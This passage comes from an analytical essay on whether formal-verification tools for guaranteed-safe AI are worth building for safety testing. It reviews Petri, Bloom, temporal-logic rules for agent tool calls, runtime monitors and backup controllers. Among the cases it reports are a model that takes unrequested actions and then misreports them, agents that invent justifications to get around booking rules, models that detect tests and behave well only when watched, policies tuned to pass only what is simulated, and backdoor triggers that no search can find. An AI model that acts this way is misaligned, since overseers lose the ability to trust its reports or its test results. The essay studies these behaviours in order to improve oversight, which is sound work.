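| Evidence from the model | Bound on failure in the model | Minimum probability of safety in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clean random runs | 3% | 0.875 |
| 3,000 clean random runs | 0.1% | 0.904 |
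| 3 million clean random runs | 0.0001% | 0.905 |
| Proof | 0 | 0.905 |

The bounds from random runs hold with 95% confidence. After the first few thousand runs, neither more simulation nor a proof improves the last column much, so the engineer would do better to improve the model. Even with a proof, guaranteeing safety with probability 0.999 over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million. Showing this from experience would take about three million real steps with no errors in the model's predictions, provided those steps were independent and typical of later use.

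The limit on ε also has to hold in the situations that the policy creates. A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, so an error rate measured in ordinary driving may be far below the rate in those situations.

Using the same ε for every row of the table favors the random runs, because their results depend on the model's probabilities as well as its list of possible events. If a demand of 3 really occurs in 20% of hours, rather than the model's 10%, the sequence 3, 3, 3 has a probability of 0.008 instead of 0.001. The faulty battery policy then fails eight times as often as the model predicts, even though the model allows every demand in the sequence. The proof for the repaired policy still holds, because it covers every sequence of demands from 1 to 3, however likely each one is.

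## Can such a search test language-model agents?

All of these calculations start from a written world model. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools such as an email account, a web browser or a company's database. A world model for such an agent is hard to write because the agent's environment includes anything a person might type. Developers still search for failures in these agents, using a substitute for each of the three parts of guaranteed-safe AI. The substitutes are usually language models too.

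### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic developed Petri, an open-source tool that tests language models automatically, and released it in October 2025. A test, or audit, works like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to explore. In one, the agent receives private information that could clear somebody of blame.
2. A language model known as the auditor talks to the agent. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the agent calls.
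3. If the conversation is going nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. Another language model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deceiving the user or helping with misuse.

By the definitions in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Petri would be fairly low on all three scales.

| Part | What Petri uses | Level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A language model that imitates people and tools | 1 of 5 |
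| Safety specification | A plain-English description that a judge model interprets | 2 of 7 |
| Verifier | Automated probing that adapts to the agent's replies | 4 of 10 |

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses 181 seed instructions to audit recent models. Each model went through every seed twice, with a different auditor each time, and three judges scored all 362 of its transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Grok 4 stood out for doing things nobody had asked for and then giving users a false account of them.

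The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A model's average depends on how many seeds let it misbehave, and researchers choose seeds to provoke bad behaviour, not to match how often each situation occurs in use. The failures Petri finds therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model will fail in use.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring one behaviour in depth. A researcher specifies the behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Bloom then generates scenarios that might bring it out, runs them with the model under test, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models this way.

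Because the scenarios come from a language model that is trying to provoke the behaviour, that share shouldn't be read as a probability of failure. The results also depend on which model plays the user. In one experiment, the model under test was instructed to become more and more cheerful. Most of the models that played the user brought this out, with a gap of about 6 points between the altered model and the normal one, but with GPT-5 the gap was only 1 point.

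Gupta and colleagues checked the judges by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's rankings were closest to the human ones, with a correlation of 0.86, and the next best of the 11 judges reached 0.75. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which matters most when a threshold decides what counts as a failure. But there were only three or four transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped the two models do well.

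Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri 3.0, released in 2026, incorporates Bloom. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that Petri's results don't depend on an AI company.

### Exact rules for tool calls

It is easier to write exact rules for tool calls than for conversation, because each call has a name, arguments, a result and a place in the sequence. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, turn company manuals into such rules. In their example, an agent that books business trips has to follow three:

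- It must check the distance of a route before booking any travel on it.
- It must not book a flight if the distance is less than 500 km.
- It may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

They write the first rule in linear temporal logic, which is similar to the signal temporal logic described earlier but applies to sequences of events:

(not booked(x, y)) W checked(x, y).

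Here x and y are the origin and destination. W means "weak until", so the agent must not book the route until it has checked the distance, and if it never checks, it must never book. A program can apply this rule to any transcript and will always get the same answer for the same transcript.

The third rule is harder because somebody has to judge whether a reason is urgent, whereas the booking system's data show whether an economy seat is available. Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented an urgent reason. Their system uses a language model to turn the text of the task and the tools' replies into facts that the formal rules can use. *Sapien* (2026), a policy language for agents, also lets a rule pass a plain-English question to a language model. Both would be at level 4 of the specification scale, where the specification is written in logic but learned components interpret some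 of its terms. If the language model wrongly accepts a reason as urgent, the formal rule will allow the booking.

MENTOR also contains a small formal world model, a graph without probabilities in which the agent chooses a call and the environment then chooses the outcome. A program can analyse the graph to identify and block calls that would make a later rule violation unavoidable.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used temporal logic to test seven models on artificial tasks with simple arithmetic tools. The rules covered which tools the agent should call, with which arguments, and in what order. Every model did worst on the overall order of its calls. The table shows three of the models.

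| Model | Correct final answers | Order checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43% | 69% |

A test that scored only final answers would have rated DeepSeek-V4-Pro highly. Whether an agent also follows the procedure matters when the procedure exists for safety. A medical agent that recommends the right drug without checking whether the patient can take it may harm the next patient by skipping the same check.

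Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and score a transcript as

1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

This score is less useful for guiding a search than the robustness scores for physical systems, because it stays at 1 until the agent breaks a rule, however close the agent comes to doing so. But it gives partial credit, so it can be used for training. After a small model was trained with a reward based mainly on this score, its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57% and its average score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. Elkoussy and Perez also used the same rules to block calls before they ran, with a warning, which improved the scores of five of the seven models. All of these results come from artificial tasks.

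Cedar, the permission language that Amazon tested and verified, can also express rules for agents. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents into Cedar and applied the result to recorded runs. Earlier researchers had written checks for 23 of the rules by hand. Of 300 runs that broke none of those 23 rules, the Cedar version would have blocked 167, because it covered more of the policy. It would also have blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Many of these blocks came from rules that require the agent to restate the patient's details and ask for confirmation first. Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under these rules.

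Most of these systems check or block behaviour that has already come up. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to falsification because it combines an adaptive search with exact checks. Its 1,600 test cases run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can use tools without affecting anything outside. A language model plays the user and adapts to what the agent does. A short program then inspects the agent's tool calls and the state of the sandbox to determine whether harm occurred. In the hardest setting, where some tool results were also malicious, attacks on four widely used agent systems succeeded in up to 94% of cases on average. The checking programs give consistent answers, but a language model writes them, so they may check the wrong thing.

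Testers can also use rules to decide what to test. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) translates AI companies' usage policies into logic and generates test requests from the result. Each request is linked to the clause it is meant to violate, so testers can see which clauses they haven't tested yet.

### What exact rules leave out

Many safety requirements for specialised agents are simple enough to state exactly. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined three sets of agent tests and found that ordinary program logic could enforce 74% of their safety and security requirements. Depending on the test set, between 47% and 81% of those needed only a check on an individual call. Program logic could not enforce others, such as requirements about tone or persona.

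Conversation is a large gap in what these searches can test. Mondl and colleagues point out that Cedar can block an agent's tool calls but not what it says, so an agent that gives a patient false advice without using a tool would pass. Reasoning is another gap, because Feng and colleagues drop any test whose outcome depends on what the agent was thinking. They do this because most deployed agents don't reveal their reasoning. Their tests could catch an agent that deletes a file, but not one that would have deleted it given the chance.

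The consequences of a tool call are also hard to restrict with a rule that is checked before the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language in which a rule can refer to earlier results and to the current state of a tool, but not to the result of the call the agent is about to make. A rule against emails that cause a customer to lose money would need a world model to predict how the customer will react.

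Some requirements compare several runs, and ordinary temporal logic can't express them because each formula is evaluated on one run at a time. For example, a bank might require an agent to make the same loan decision if the applicant had a different name. Elkoussy and Perez mention a similar limit for rules that stop parallel tool calls from interfering with each other.

Even when a rule can be written exactly, its translation into a formal language may be wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Anand and colleagues look for such errors by having one language model write the rules and another write example transcripts, labelled as acceptable or not. A program then finds the transcripts whose labels conflict with the rules.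 This is another way to test a specification, but it can miss an error that both models make.

Exact rules can also be compared with a judge model. Elkoussy and Perez applied the rule that every name or number in an agent's answer must appear in some tool's output, and asked a judge whether the tool outputs supported the answer. The rule and the judge agreed on 78% of 1,917 transcripts, only slightly more than expected by chance. The rule accepted 21% of answers and the judge 6%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time if each had accepted answers at random at those rates. They differed partly because the rule accepts any answer without names or numbers, including a refusal.

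### Agents that recognise a test

Both kinds of check assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would have picked out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones.

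These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it then changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed how models behaved in safety-relevant situations by altering the internal activity associated with recognising tests. A model that recognises a test might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

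If an agent can recognise tests, a statistical bound on its failure rate can be wrong. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of real conversations but recognises 98% of tests and behaves well in those. It then fails in only 0.1% of tests. A tester who runs 300 random tests has a 74% chance of seeing no failure, and would then report a 95% upper confidence bound of 1%, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests without seeing a failure would push the bound even further below the true rate.

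Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise anything implausible. With both changes, signs that Claude models had recognised the test fell by a median of 47%. But the changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models seem to have missed them, which could make a model look safer than it is.

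*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. A model comparing an audit with a real conversation then mistook the audit for the real one 33% of the time, up from 5%. If the two were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%. The rate of cheating by the tested models did not change significantly, so less realistic tests may not have missed much cheating by these models. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* goes further by running coding agents such as Claude Code in a sandbox, with the same software, instructions and tools as in normal use.

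### Would a formal world model give the test away?

A formal world model could remove some of the clues that an agent is being tested. A language model that makes up tool results may contradict itself, for example by giving a bank account two different balances. A formal model keeps track of the balance, and so does real banking software in a sandbox. But an agent receives text, so something still has to turn a formal state such as "a customer wants a refund" into the customer's email. That will usually be a language model, and its style may reveal the test.

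Other clues come from the situation itself. Petri's seeds often give an agent unusual authority or access to secrets, and Anthropic notes that removing these would defeat the purpose of the test. Even a perfectly realistic test can be recognisable because the situation is so rare in real use. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a test, and half of all tests offer an easy way to steal money, while only one real conversation in 100,000 does. An agent that notices such an opportunity can then be 98% confident that it is in a test.

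Testers could hide this clue by making such opportunities as rare in tests as they are in reality, but they would then need 100,000 conversations for each one and would lose the main advantage of a guided search. A formal world model doesn't solve this problem, and using one to search for the most extreme situations could make it worse.

### Testing the plan instead of the planner

Testers can avoid much of the problem by testing what an agent has produced. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows the verifier to check an AI system's output instead of the system itself. If a language model writes the few lines of code for the battery policy, engineers can run that code in the world model a million times without running the language model again. A simulated reading of 4 is the same as a real one, so the code can't use its input to distinguish a test from real use.

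The language model could still have prepared for the test when it wrote the code. If it knew that engineers simulate only 24 hours, it could write a policy that stops charging the battery on the second day. It might also know about an error in the world model and choose a plan that is safe only in the simulation. If engineers send back counterexamples to improve its plan, it learns more about what they test.

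Engineers can limit these tricks by restricting what a policy can observe and remember. The battery policy has no clock or memory and reads one whole number, so engineers can list what it does for every possible reading. A policy with a camera, a clock and thousands of lines of code has many more places where a condition could be hidden.

This separation works best for things that are complete before anyone uses them, such as a controller, a delivery schedule or a piece of software. It doesn't work for an agent that negotiates with suppliers by email, because the agent writes its next email only after seeing each reply. Testing the negotiation requires running the language model again, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

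### Planted flaws

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom could detect flaws they had planted. They secretly instructed Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as forming an inappropriate emotional bond with the user. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its normal version. Neither the model playing the user nor the judge was given these instructions. Bloom clearly distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about as often.

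Detecting nine of the ten flaws would give an estimated detection power of 0.9, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to nearly 1. The task was easier than a real audit because the researchers told Bloom which behaviour to look for, while an auditor usually doesn't know what is wrong, or whether anything is. The models also weren't trying to hide their behaviour from testers.

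### Triggers that no search will find

The hardest flaw to find is a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until its input contains a secret trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular string of 128 random bits. Trying all 2^128 strings (about 3.4 × 10^38) at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. A score can't guide the search if a string with 127 correct bits has the same effect as one with none. Any feasible search then has a detection power of practically zero, so a clean result is almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

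Looking inside the model may not help either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* cites work on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, meaning roughly that finding one would be as hard as breaking a code.

Proof has an advantage over search because a proof that covers every possible input also covers a backdoor's trigger, even if nobody knows what the trigger is. If a backdoor can cause a violation in the world model, no valid proof of safety exists, so the gatekeeper will not let the language model act. But engineers can't yet prove much about how a large language model will behave, so a harmless model would also fail to get a proof, and the failure would not show whether a model has a backdoor.

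The proof would also have to treat the input as nondeterministic. If the world model instead assigned probabilities to users' messages based on ordinary conversations, the trigger would have a negligible probability. A proof that the language model fails less than once in a million conversations could then be correct despite the backdoor, even though an attacker who knows the trigger can send it every time.

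For now, it is more practical to prove something about a small program that controls what the agent can do. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a separate program written in Lean checks each tool call against a formal policy, using earlier actions and the current state of the system. A proof guarantees that the program lets through only calls the policy allows. If a trigger made the agent request a forbidden payment, the program would refuse it. The agent could still do harm through permitted calls or what it writes to people.

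## Does the value of the tools for testing justify building them?

A small verified program that blocks an agent's forbidden payments is worth having whatever else happens. The full set of tools for guaranteed-safe AI is a much bigger investment, because it includes languages for world models and specifications, and verifiers that can handle them. If nobody ever proves an important AI system safe, the failures people found by searching the models wouldn't show that the money was well spent, because the funders could have paid for testing tools in the first place.

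### What to compare the tools with

Let p be the probability that the proofs succeed. V(proof) is the value of the tools if they do, and V(fallback) is their value if people can use them only for searching and other lesser purposes. V(testing) is the value of a testing programme that engineers design for testing from the start. With C for the costs, the proof tools are the better investment if

p·V(proof) + (1 − p)·V(fallback) − C(proof tools) > V(testing) − C(testing).

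Nobody has measured these quantities, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose successful proofs are worth 100, the fallback 20 and direct testing 18, and that the proof tools cost 10 and the testing programme 3. The left side is then 80p + 10 and the right side is 15, so p must exceed about 6%. If the fallback is worth only 12, perhaps because testers waste time on spurious counterexamples, p must exceed about 15%.

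The value of proof matters as much as its probability. Someone who thinks proofs will cover only a few unimportant systems might value them at 40 instead of 100. If the fallback is worth 20, p then has to exceed 25%.

Testing alone justifies the tools only if the condition holds even when p is zero. The fallback would then have to be worth more than 25, 7 more than direct testing, to make up for the extra cost. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that, because the engineers who found failures in ACAS X and TaxiNet used models made for simulation, and a model made for proof usually needs more work before testers can use it.

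The formula also assumes that funders must choose one programme and pay for all of it at the start. Suppose instead that a pilot costing 0.5 could settle whether the proofs will work. The funders would build the proof tools if the pilot succeeded and the testing programme if it failed. With the original numbers, the pilot is worth running if p is above 0.7%, so even a sceptic might fund it.

Real pilot projects provide less conclusive evidence. In Galois' *High Voltage*, a project that RAND conceived and funded, two companies are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the Linux kernel's software for private networks. Galois presents the project as useful whether or not the proof succeeds. But a successful proof would be much stronger evidence about the prospects for verifying software than about the prospects for proving a driving policy safe.

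### A researcher who tried both

Alastair Donaldson (2026) describes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* spending about twelve years on formal methods and then moving to fuzzing because it found real bugs in very large programs with far less trouble.

His main attempt at proof was GPUVerify, a tool for proving that programs that run on graphics chips have no data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them changes it. Because a program may have thousands of threads, the tool analyzed two at a time and made cautious assumptions about what the others might do. This overapproximation worked for most programs in the public benchmark collections, and the tool found several real races. But when a proof failed, users couldn't easily tell a false alarm from a real bug, and a small change to a program could make the solver far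 slower for no apparent reason.

Donaldson then recruited an undergraduate to write a fuzzer for the compilers that translate such programs into machine code. The fuzzer found more than 50 bugs, with no false alarms.

His next fuzzer, GraphicsFuzz, didn't even need a correct image to compare against. Graphics languages let chips round numbers in different ways, so a program can have more than one correct image. GraphicsFuzz therefore changed a program in ways that should not affect the image, and compared the images before and after. It found bugs in every combination of chip and driver that the team tried. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a phone. Testers could test a driving policy in the same way by repainting a parked car and checking that the policy steers as it did before. They would need a simulator, but no formal model of traffic.

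The bug counts suggest that direct testing can be very valuable. But the counts aren't a direct comparison of proof with fuzzing, since GPUVerify checked programs and the fuzzers checked compilers.

A later project is better evidence for the fallback. Donaldson's group and engineers at Google wrote a small formal model of SPIR-V, an intermediate language for graphics programs, because its rules about the order in which parts of a program may run were confusing. The model helped them to correct the official rules, and they also used it to generate tests:

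1. A tool called Alloy produces a valid graph from the model, showing which parts of a program can follow which.
2. The testers choose a random path through the graph.
3. They fill in code that forces the program to follow this path and records the path it actually takes.
4. If the two paths differ, the compiler has made a mistake.

The project exposed many previously unknown bugs in compilers and translators from several companies. The model supplied programs that no human would write and the right answer for each. But the model was small, and the team didn't need a verifier that could handle large systems. The project is therefore better evidence for writing formal models than for building the full set of proof tools.

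### Are there clean properties to test?

The same question came up in a short exchange in June 2021. Rohin Shah (2021) summarised the post *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* in *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, an issue of an AI alignment newsletter. The post was pessimistic about using formal verification to prevent disasters from misaligned AI. Even the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which aims to build provably beneficial systems, was talking about proofs with informal specifications.

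Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, replied in the comments on *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* that writing safety properties in code is useful even if nobody proves them. He said that writing a property clears up confusion about what people want, and that a computer can then search for counterexamples. He added that this tends to make teams more productive and might lead machine-learning researchers to value specifications more.

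Shah doubted it would help much, because "we just don't get such clean safety properties". He preferred to train a model of what counts as safe, treat it as a good but imperfect specification, and test against that. Hatfield-Dodds liked this idea too, but thought some exact properties were still worth testing, such as whether every number in a layer of a neural network is finite. A network can pass this test and still be unsafe, but an infinite number means that something has gone wrong.

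Later evidence favours each of them in a different setting. Clean properties are common for specialised agents, since ordinary program logic could enforce most of the requirements in the agent tests described earlier. For open-ended conversation, testers mostly rely on judge models, as Shah preferred. But his approach has a weakness: a strong search may find cases that fool the learned standard, as happened with the scorer for the robot's drawer task.

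Neither position supports building proof tools for testing. If Shah is right, testers need a learned judge instead of a formal specification. If Hatfield-Dodds is right, they need a way to write properties and a program to search for violations, and his library already provides both. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that about a million developers use it (*Formal Verification is Overrated*, 2024). They write properties and test the code directly, without first writing a full specification.

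### Does a world model only move the problem?

In the same talk, Hatfield-Dodds criticised three plans for using formal verification to make AI safe.

The first is to prove things about a model's weights. He considers this hopeless, because even a small language model has billions of parameters. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the proof, but the proof would then be about a different system. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, which otherwise favours formal methods, also rejects this plan as a nonstarter.

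Hatfield-Dodds said that the second plan, guaranteed-safe AI, moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on direct threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

Threat modelling takes little effort, and a search needs it anyway to decide which dangers and disturbances to include, but it can't replace the search. An engineer listing the battery's dangers might well write down "late meter", but would have to calculate or simulate to discover that it causes a failure only after three hours of heavy demand. A world model is most useful for dangers like this one, which arise from a combination of parts that each look harmless.

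The third plan is to have AI write verified software. Hatfield-Dodds mostly likes this, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for making general AI safe. Machine learning will still do better at some tasks, so people will use it for those. He also points out that a tool that only gives advice is easy to turn into an agent, because a user can put it in a loop and carry out whatever it recommends.

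### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson observes that nobody has a proof of good behaviour for any physical machine in use today. He argues that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, so somebody would have produced one if it were practical. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would lower a 50% chance of failure only to about 40%.

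He also argues that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting the effects of a new virus might require simulating all of them for years. A commenter objected that nobody needs such a simulation to prove a narrower claim, for instance that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens.

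Some of Dickson's criticism applies only to proof. He says the claims would be much more reasonable if researchers wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, which is close to what a search and a batch of random runs can provide. But he also finds an estimate that a machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. His point about complexity applies to testing as well, because testers can't search a model of the human body if nobody can write one. They do have the advantage of being able to learn something from a partial model, as they did with the simulation of a single road junction.

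Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, even though it may not succeed. To critics who say the world model only moves the problem, she replies that every plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes people write them down so that others can check them. She expects it to work best where the science is solid and the behaviour isn't chaotic, as in power grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots. Engineers could still apply the approach widely by building many narrow applications.

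Ammann also expects developers to reuse world models and specifications for one AI system after another, which spreads the cost. Suppose, in the illustrative calculation, that five systems share each set of tools and the values are per system. The proof tools then cost 2 per system and the testing programme 0.6. If the fallback is worth 20, the proof tools are the better choice even when p is zero. If it is worth 12, p still has to exceed about 8%. Once the cost is shared, the choice therefore depends mainly on whether the fallback is better or worse than direct testing.

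Steve Omohundro, who wrote one of the papers that Dickson criticises, was more optimistic about timing. In a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. AI has since proved security properties of widely used software, for example in Anthropic and Theorem's project. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. His doubts were about modelling and specification, and he feared that an AI that could do these well would arrive too late to help.

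Omohundro also points out that running a model forward is only one way to learn about it. His example is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a frictionless spring. Its energy, ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, so a weight released at rest 2 centimetres from the centre never moves further out. A simulation could confirm this only for the period it covered.

A chip designer in the same discussion thought simulation was worth the effort. Digital logic is far simpler than the physical world, and chip companies have strong incentives to make their designs easy to check, yet engineers can formally verify only small parts of them. The designer expected AI to advance faster than verification. One suggestion was to run enough tests that every neuron in a network is active at least once and inactive at least once. This would be a weak requirement, because two neurons could meet it with one test where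 both are active and another where both are inactive, without showing what happens when only one is active.

Omohundro agreed that testing is good for a first pass, and that it gives statistical bounds when the tests resemble later use. But he objected that attackers look for the unusual inputs missing from the tests.

This disagreement largely determines V(proof). A proof may add very little to a few thousand random runs without a failure if the concern is ordinary accidents, as the earlier calculation with an imperfect model showed. It may add more when an attacker, or an AI system, is looking for a way around the rules, because the first input they use may be one that random tests would meet once in a trillion runs.

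But a proof doesn't help much against an attacker if the specification is weak. Another participant remarked that a builder could follow every modern design rule and still deliberately build a bridge that collapses, because the rules assume the builder means well. Omohundro answered that people could at least be sure the builder had followed the rules, without trusting an expert's word.

### Monitors, backup controllers and verified parts

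Even if nobody could prove a powerful policy safe, the tools would have uses besides searching for failures. The 2024 position paper names verified components, rather than test harnesses, as the benefit of a partial success, and Ammann likewise emphasises secure infrastructure.

A backup controller can be worth more than any amount of testing when a safe action is always available. Suppose a neural network decides how much charge to add to the battery, and nobody can prove anything about it. The meter reading is still an hour late, and demand is at most 3 units an hour. If the late reading is r and the battery received a units in the last hour, the current charge is at least r + a − 3. A small program can use this bound to check the network's choice, b. It accepts b only if r + a − 3 + b − 3 is at least 3, and otherwise adds 3.

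In the sequence that broke the original policy, the reading in the third hour was 4 and the battery had received 2 in the hour before, so the charge was at least 3. Adding 2 might have left the charge at 2, so the program would have refused a proposal to do so and added 3 instead. With this arrangement, the charge never falls below 3, whatever the network does. The proof covers a few lines of code and the world model, but not the network.

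It works because adding 3 is always safe. A car on a crowded motorway may have no action that is always safe, since stopping can also cause a crash, and an agent that has sent a harmful email can't take it back.

A runtime monitor needs even less. The world model has to predict well enough for a real change to stand out, but nobody has to prove anything. Under the original policy, for example, the battery's charge should never fall by more than 1 in an hour. If the monitor records a fall of 2, either demand has gone above 3 or something is broken, and the operators know their model is wrong. Such a monitor helps only after deployment, though, and the first deviation it records may be the accident itself.

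Verified components protect the computers that AI runs on. Donaldson's current project, the ARIA-funded Keystone, aims to verify the software that serves language models to users. Its specification is unusually clean because a language model uses a fixed mathematical function to compute the probabilities for its next word from its weights and the preceding text. The team wants to prove that fast software computes the same function. Such a proof could stop one customer's data from leaking to another on a shared chip, but it wouldn't show that what the model writes is safe. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes formally verified protocols for data centres to protect AI models from the most capable foreign spies.

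Written specifications remain useful too, because regulators, operators and the public can argue about them before anyone builds a system to meet them. Engineers can also give the same specification to several suppliers.

The full value of these other uses shouldn't be added to the fallback, because funders could buy many of them directly. Keystone doesn't need a world model of traffic, and engineers built monitors and backup controllers long before guaranteed-safe AI. Suppose search with the proof tools is worth 12 and the other uses add 15. The fallback is then worth 27, and the tools seem justified even if p is zero. But if the same 15 costs 5 when bought separately, the alternative is worth 18 + 15 − 3 − 5 = 25, and p has to exceed about 11% again. Only the uses that depend on a shared world model count clearly in favour of the proof tools.

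### How experts rate this work

Experts disagree more about this kind of research than about most others. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability. The table shows the variance of their ratings, where higher variance means more disagreement.

| Research area | Variance for importance | Variance for tractability |
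|---|---|---|
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.63 | 2.97 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Verifiable architectures had the highest combined variance of any area, while the two areas closest to testing were among those with the most agreement. However, only 12 experts rated verifiable architectures, and the category is much broader than guaranteed-safe AI. High variance also doesn't mean a low rating, since it can occur when some experts are very enthusiastic and others see no point in the work. In terms of the formula, the experts disagreed about both p and V(proof), so averaging their answers would hide that some of them would fund this work and others wouldn't.

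In a more recent ranking, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, puts the narrower goal of formally verifying security properties ninth in importance. One reason it gives is that AI agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. It acknowledges that verification can't remove every risk, but expects coding agents to make it practical for many parts of the infrastructure. This supports verifying the software around an AI system, but has little bearing on whether anyone will prove the AI's own behaviour safe.

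### When AI makes both sides cheaper

Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that verifying software was too expensive for almost everyone until AI began to change that. Donaldson notes that the verified operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof, and that updating the proofs for one feature added later took one person about a year of work.

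*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person, using ordinary consumer AI subscriptions, built a verified system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design. The paper concludes that machine checking, once an overhead, is now essential because nobody could otherwise trust code that AI writes so quickly. Its author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that others could do the same.

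Donaldson expects AI to help less with fully automatic verification, because a language model doesn't reduce the enormous number of states the tool has to explore. AI helps more with writing proofs, because a simple program can reject invalid ones, and with repairing proofs when the code changes. Repair also matters for AI policies, since developers retrain them often, but a retrained network still contains no programmer's reasoning for a prover to build on.

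AI makes testing cheaper too, because language models can write simulators, propose disturbances and sort through counterexamples. If the costs of both programmes fall, the gap between them shrinks and the choice depends more on how the fallback compares with direct testing, as it does with reuse. AI could also help to close that gap by helping to turn a proof model into a test model, for example by narrowing the limits on disturbances and adding likelihoods.

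The work of checking whether a model is right shrinks more slowly than the work of writing it. An AI system can write a traffic model in an afternoon, but somebody still has to compare it with real traffic, where rare events remain rare. Ammann doesn't want AI to take over the modelling completely, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could then introduce errors that nobody notices. She wants narrow AI assistants that suggest parts of a model and produce surprising counterexamples, while human experts remain able to audit the whole model. Donaldson adds that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification, so reviewing and fuzzing specifications becomes more important as AI writes more of the proofs. Searching for failures is therefore useful even when the proofs succeed.

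### When a clean search looks like a guarantee

Hatfield-Dodds complained that many papers on formal verification already claim too much. The risk of overclaiming is greater if developers keep the tools but give up on proof without saying so. The world model, the specification and the gatekeeper would all look the same, and developers might still report that the policy had "passed the verifier". A manager who reads this may not know that the verifier only searched for failures.

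The difference could be large in practice. After 3,000 random runs without a failure, a policy may still fail in up to 0.1% of journeys, even if the model is perfect. A fleet that makes a million journeys a day could have a thousand failures a day. A guided search may not give any upper limit on the failure rate.

A mistake like this reduces the value of the fallback, and could make it negative if people deploy a dangerous system they would otherwise have held back. In the first example, suppose misplaced confidence lowers that value by an average of 6, from 20 to 14. Then p has to exceed about 13% instead of 6%. Ordinary testing can also mislead people, but it isn't presented as guaranteed safety.

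The fallback also loses one of the main benefits that Ammann claims for proof. Two countries that don't trust each other can both check a proof that a system stays within agreed limits. If one of them reports a search that found nothing, the other has to trust that the search was thorough and that nobody deleted the failures. But either country can replay a counterexample and see the violation. A shared world model would therefore be better for exposing an unsafe system than for persuading a rival that a system is safe.

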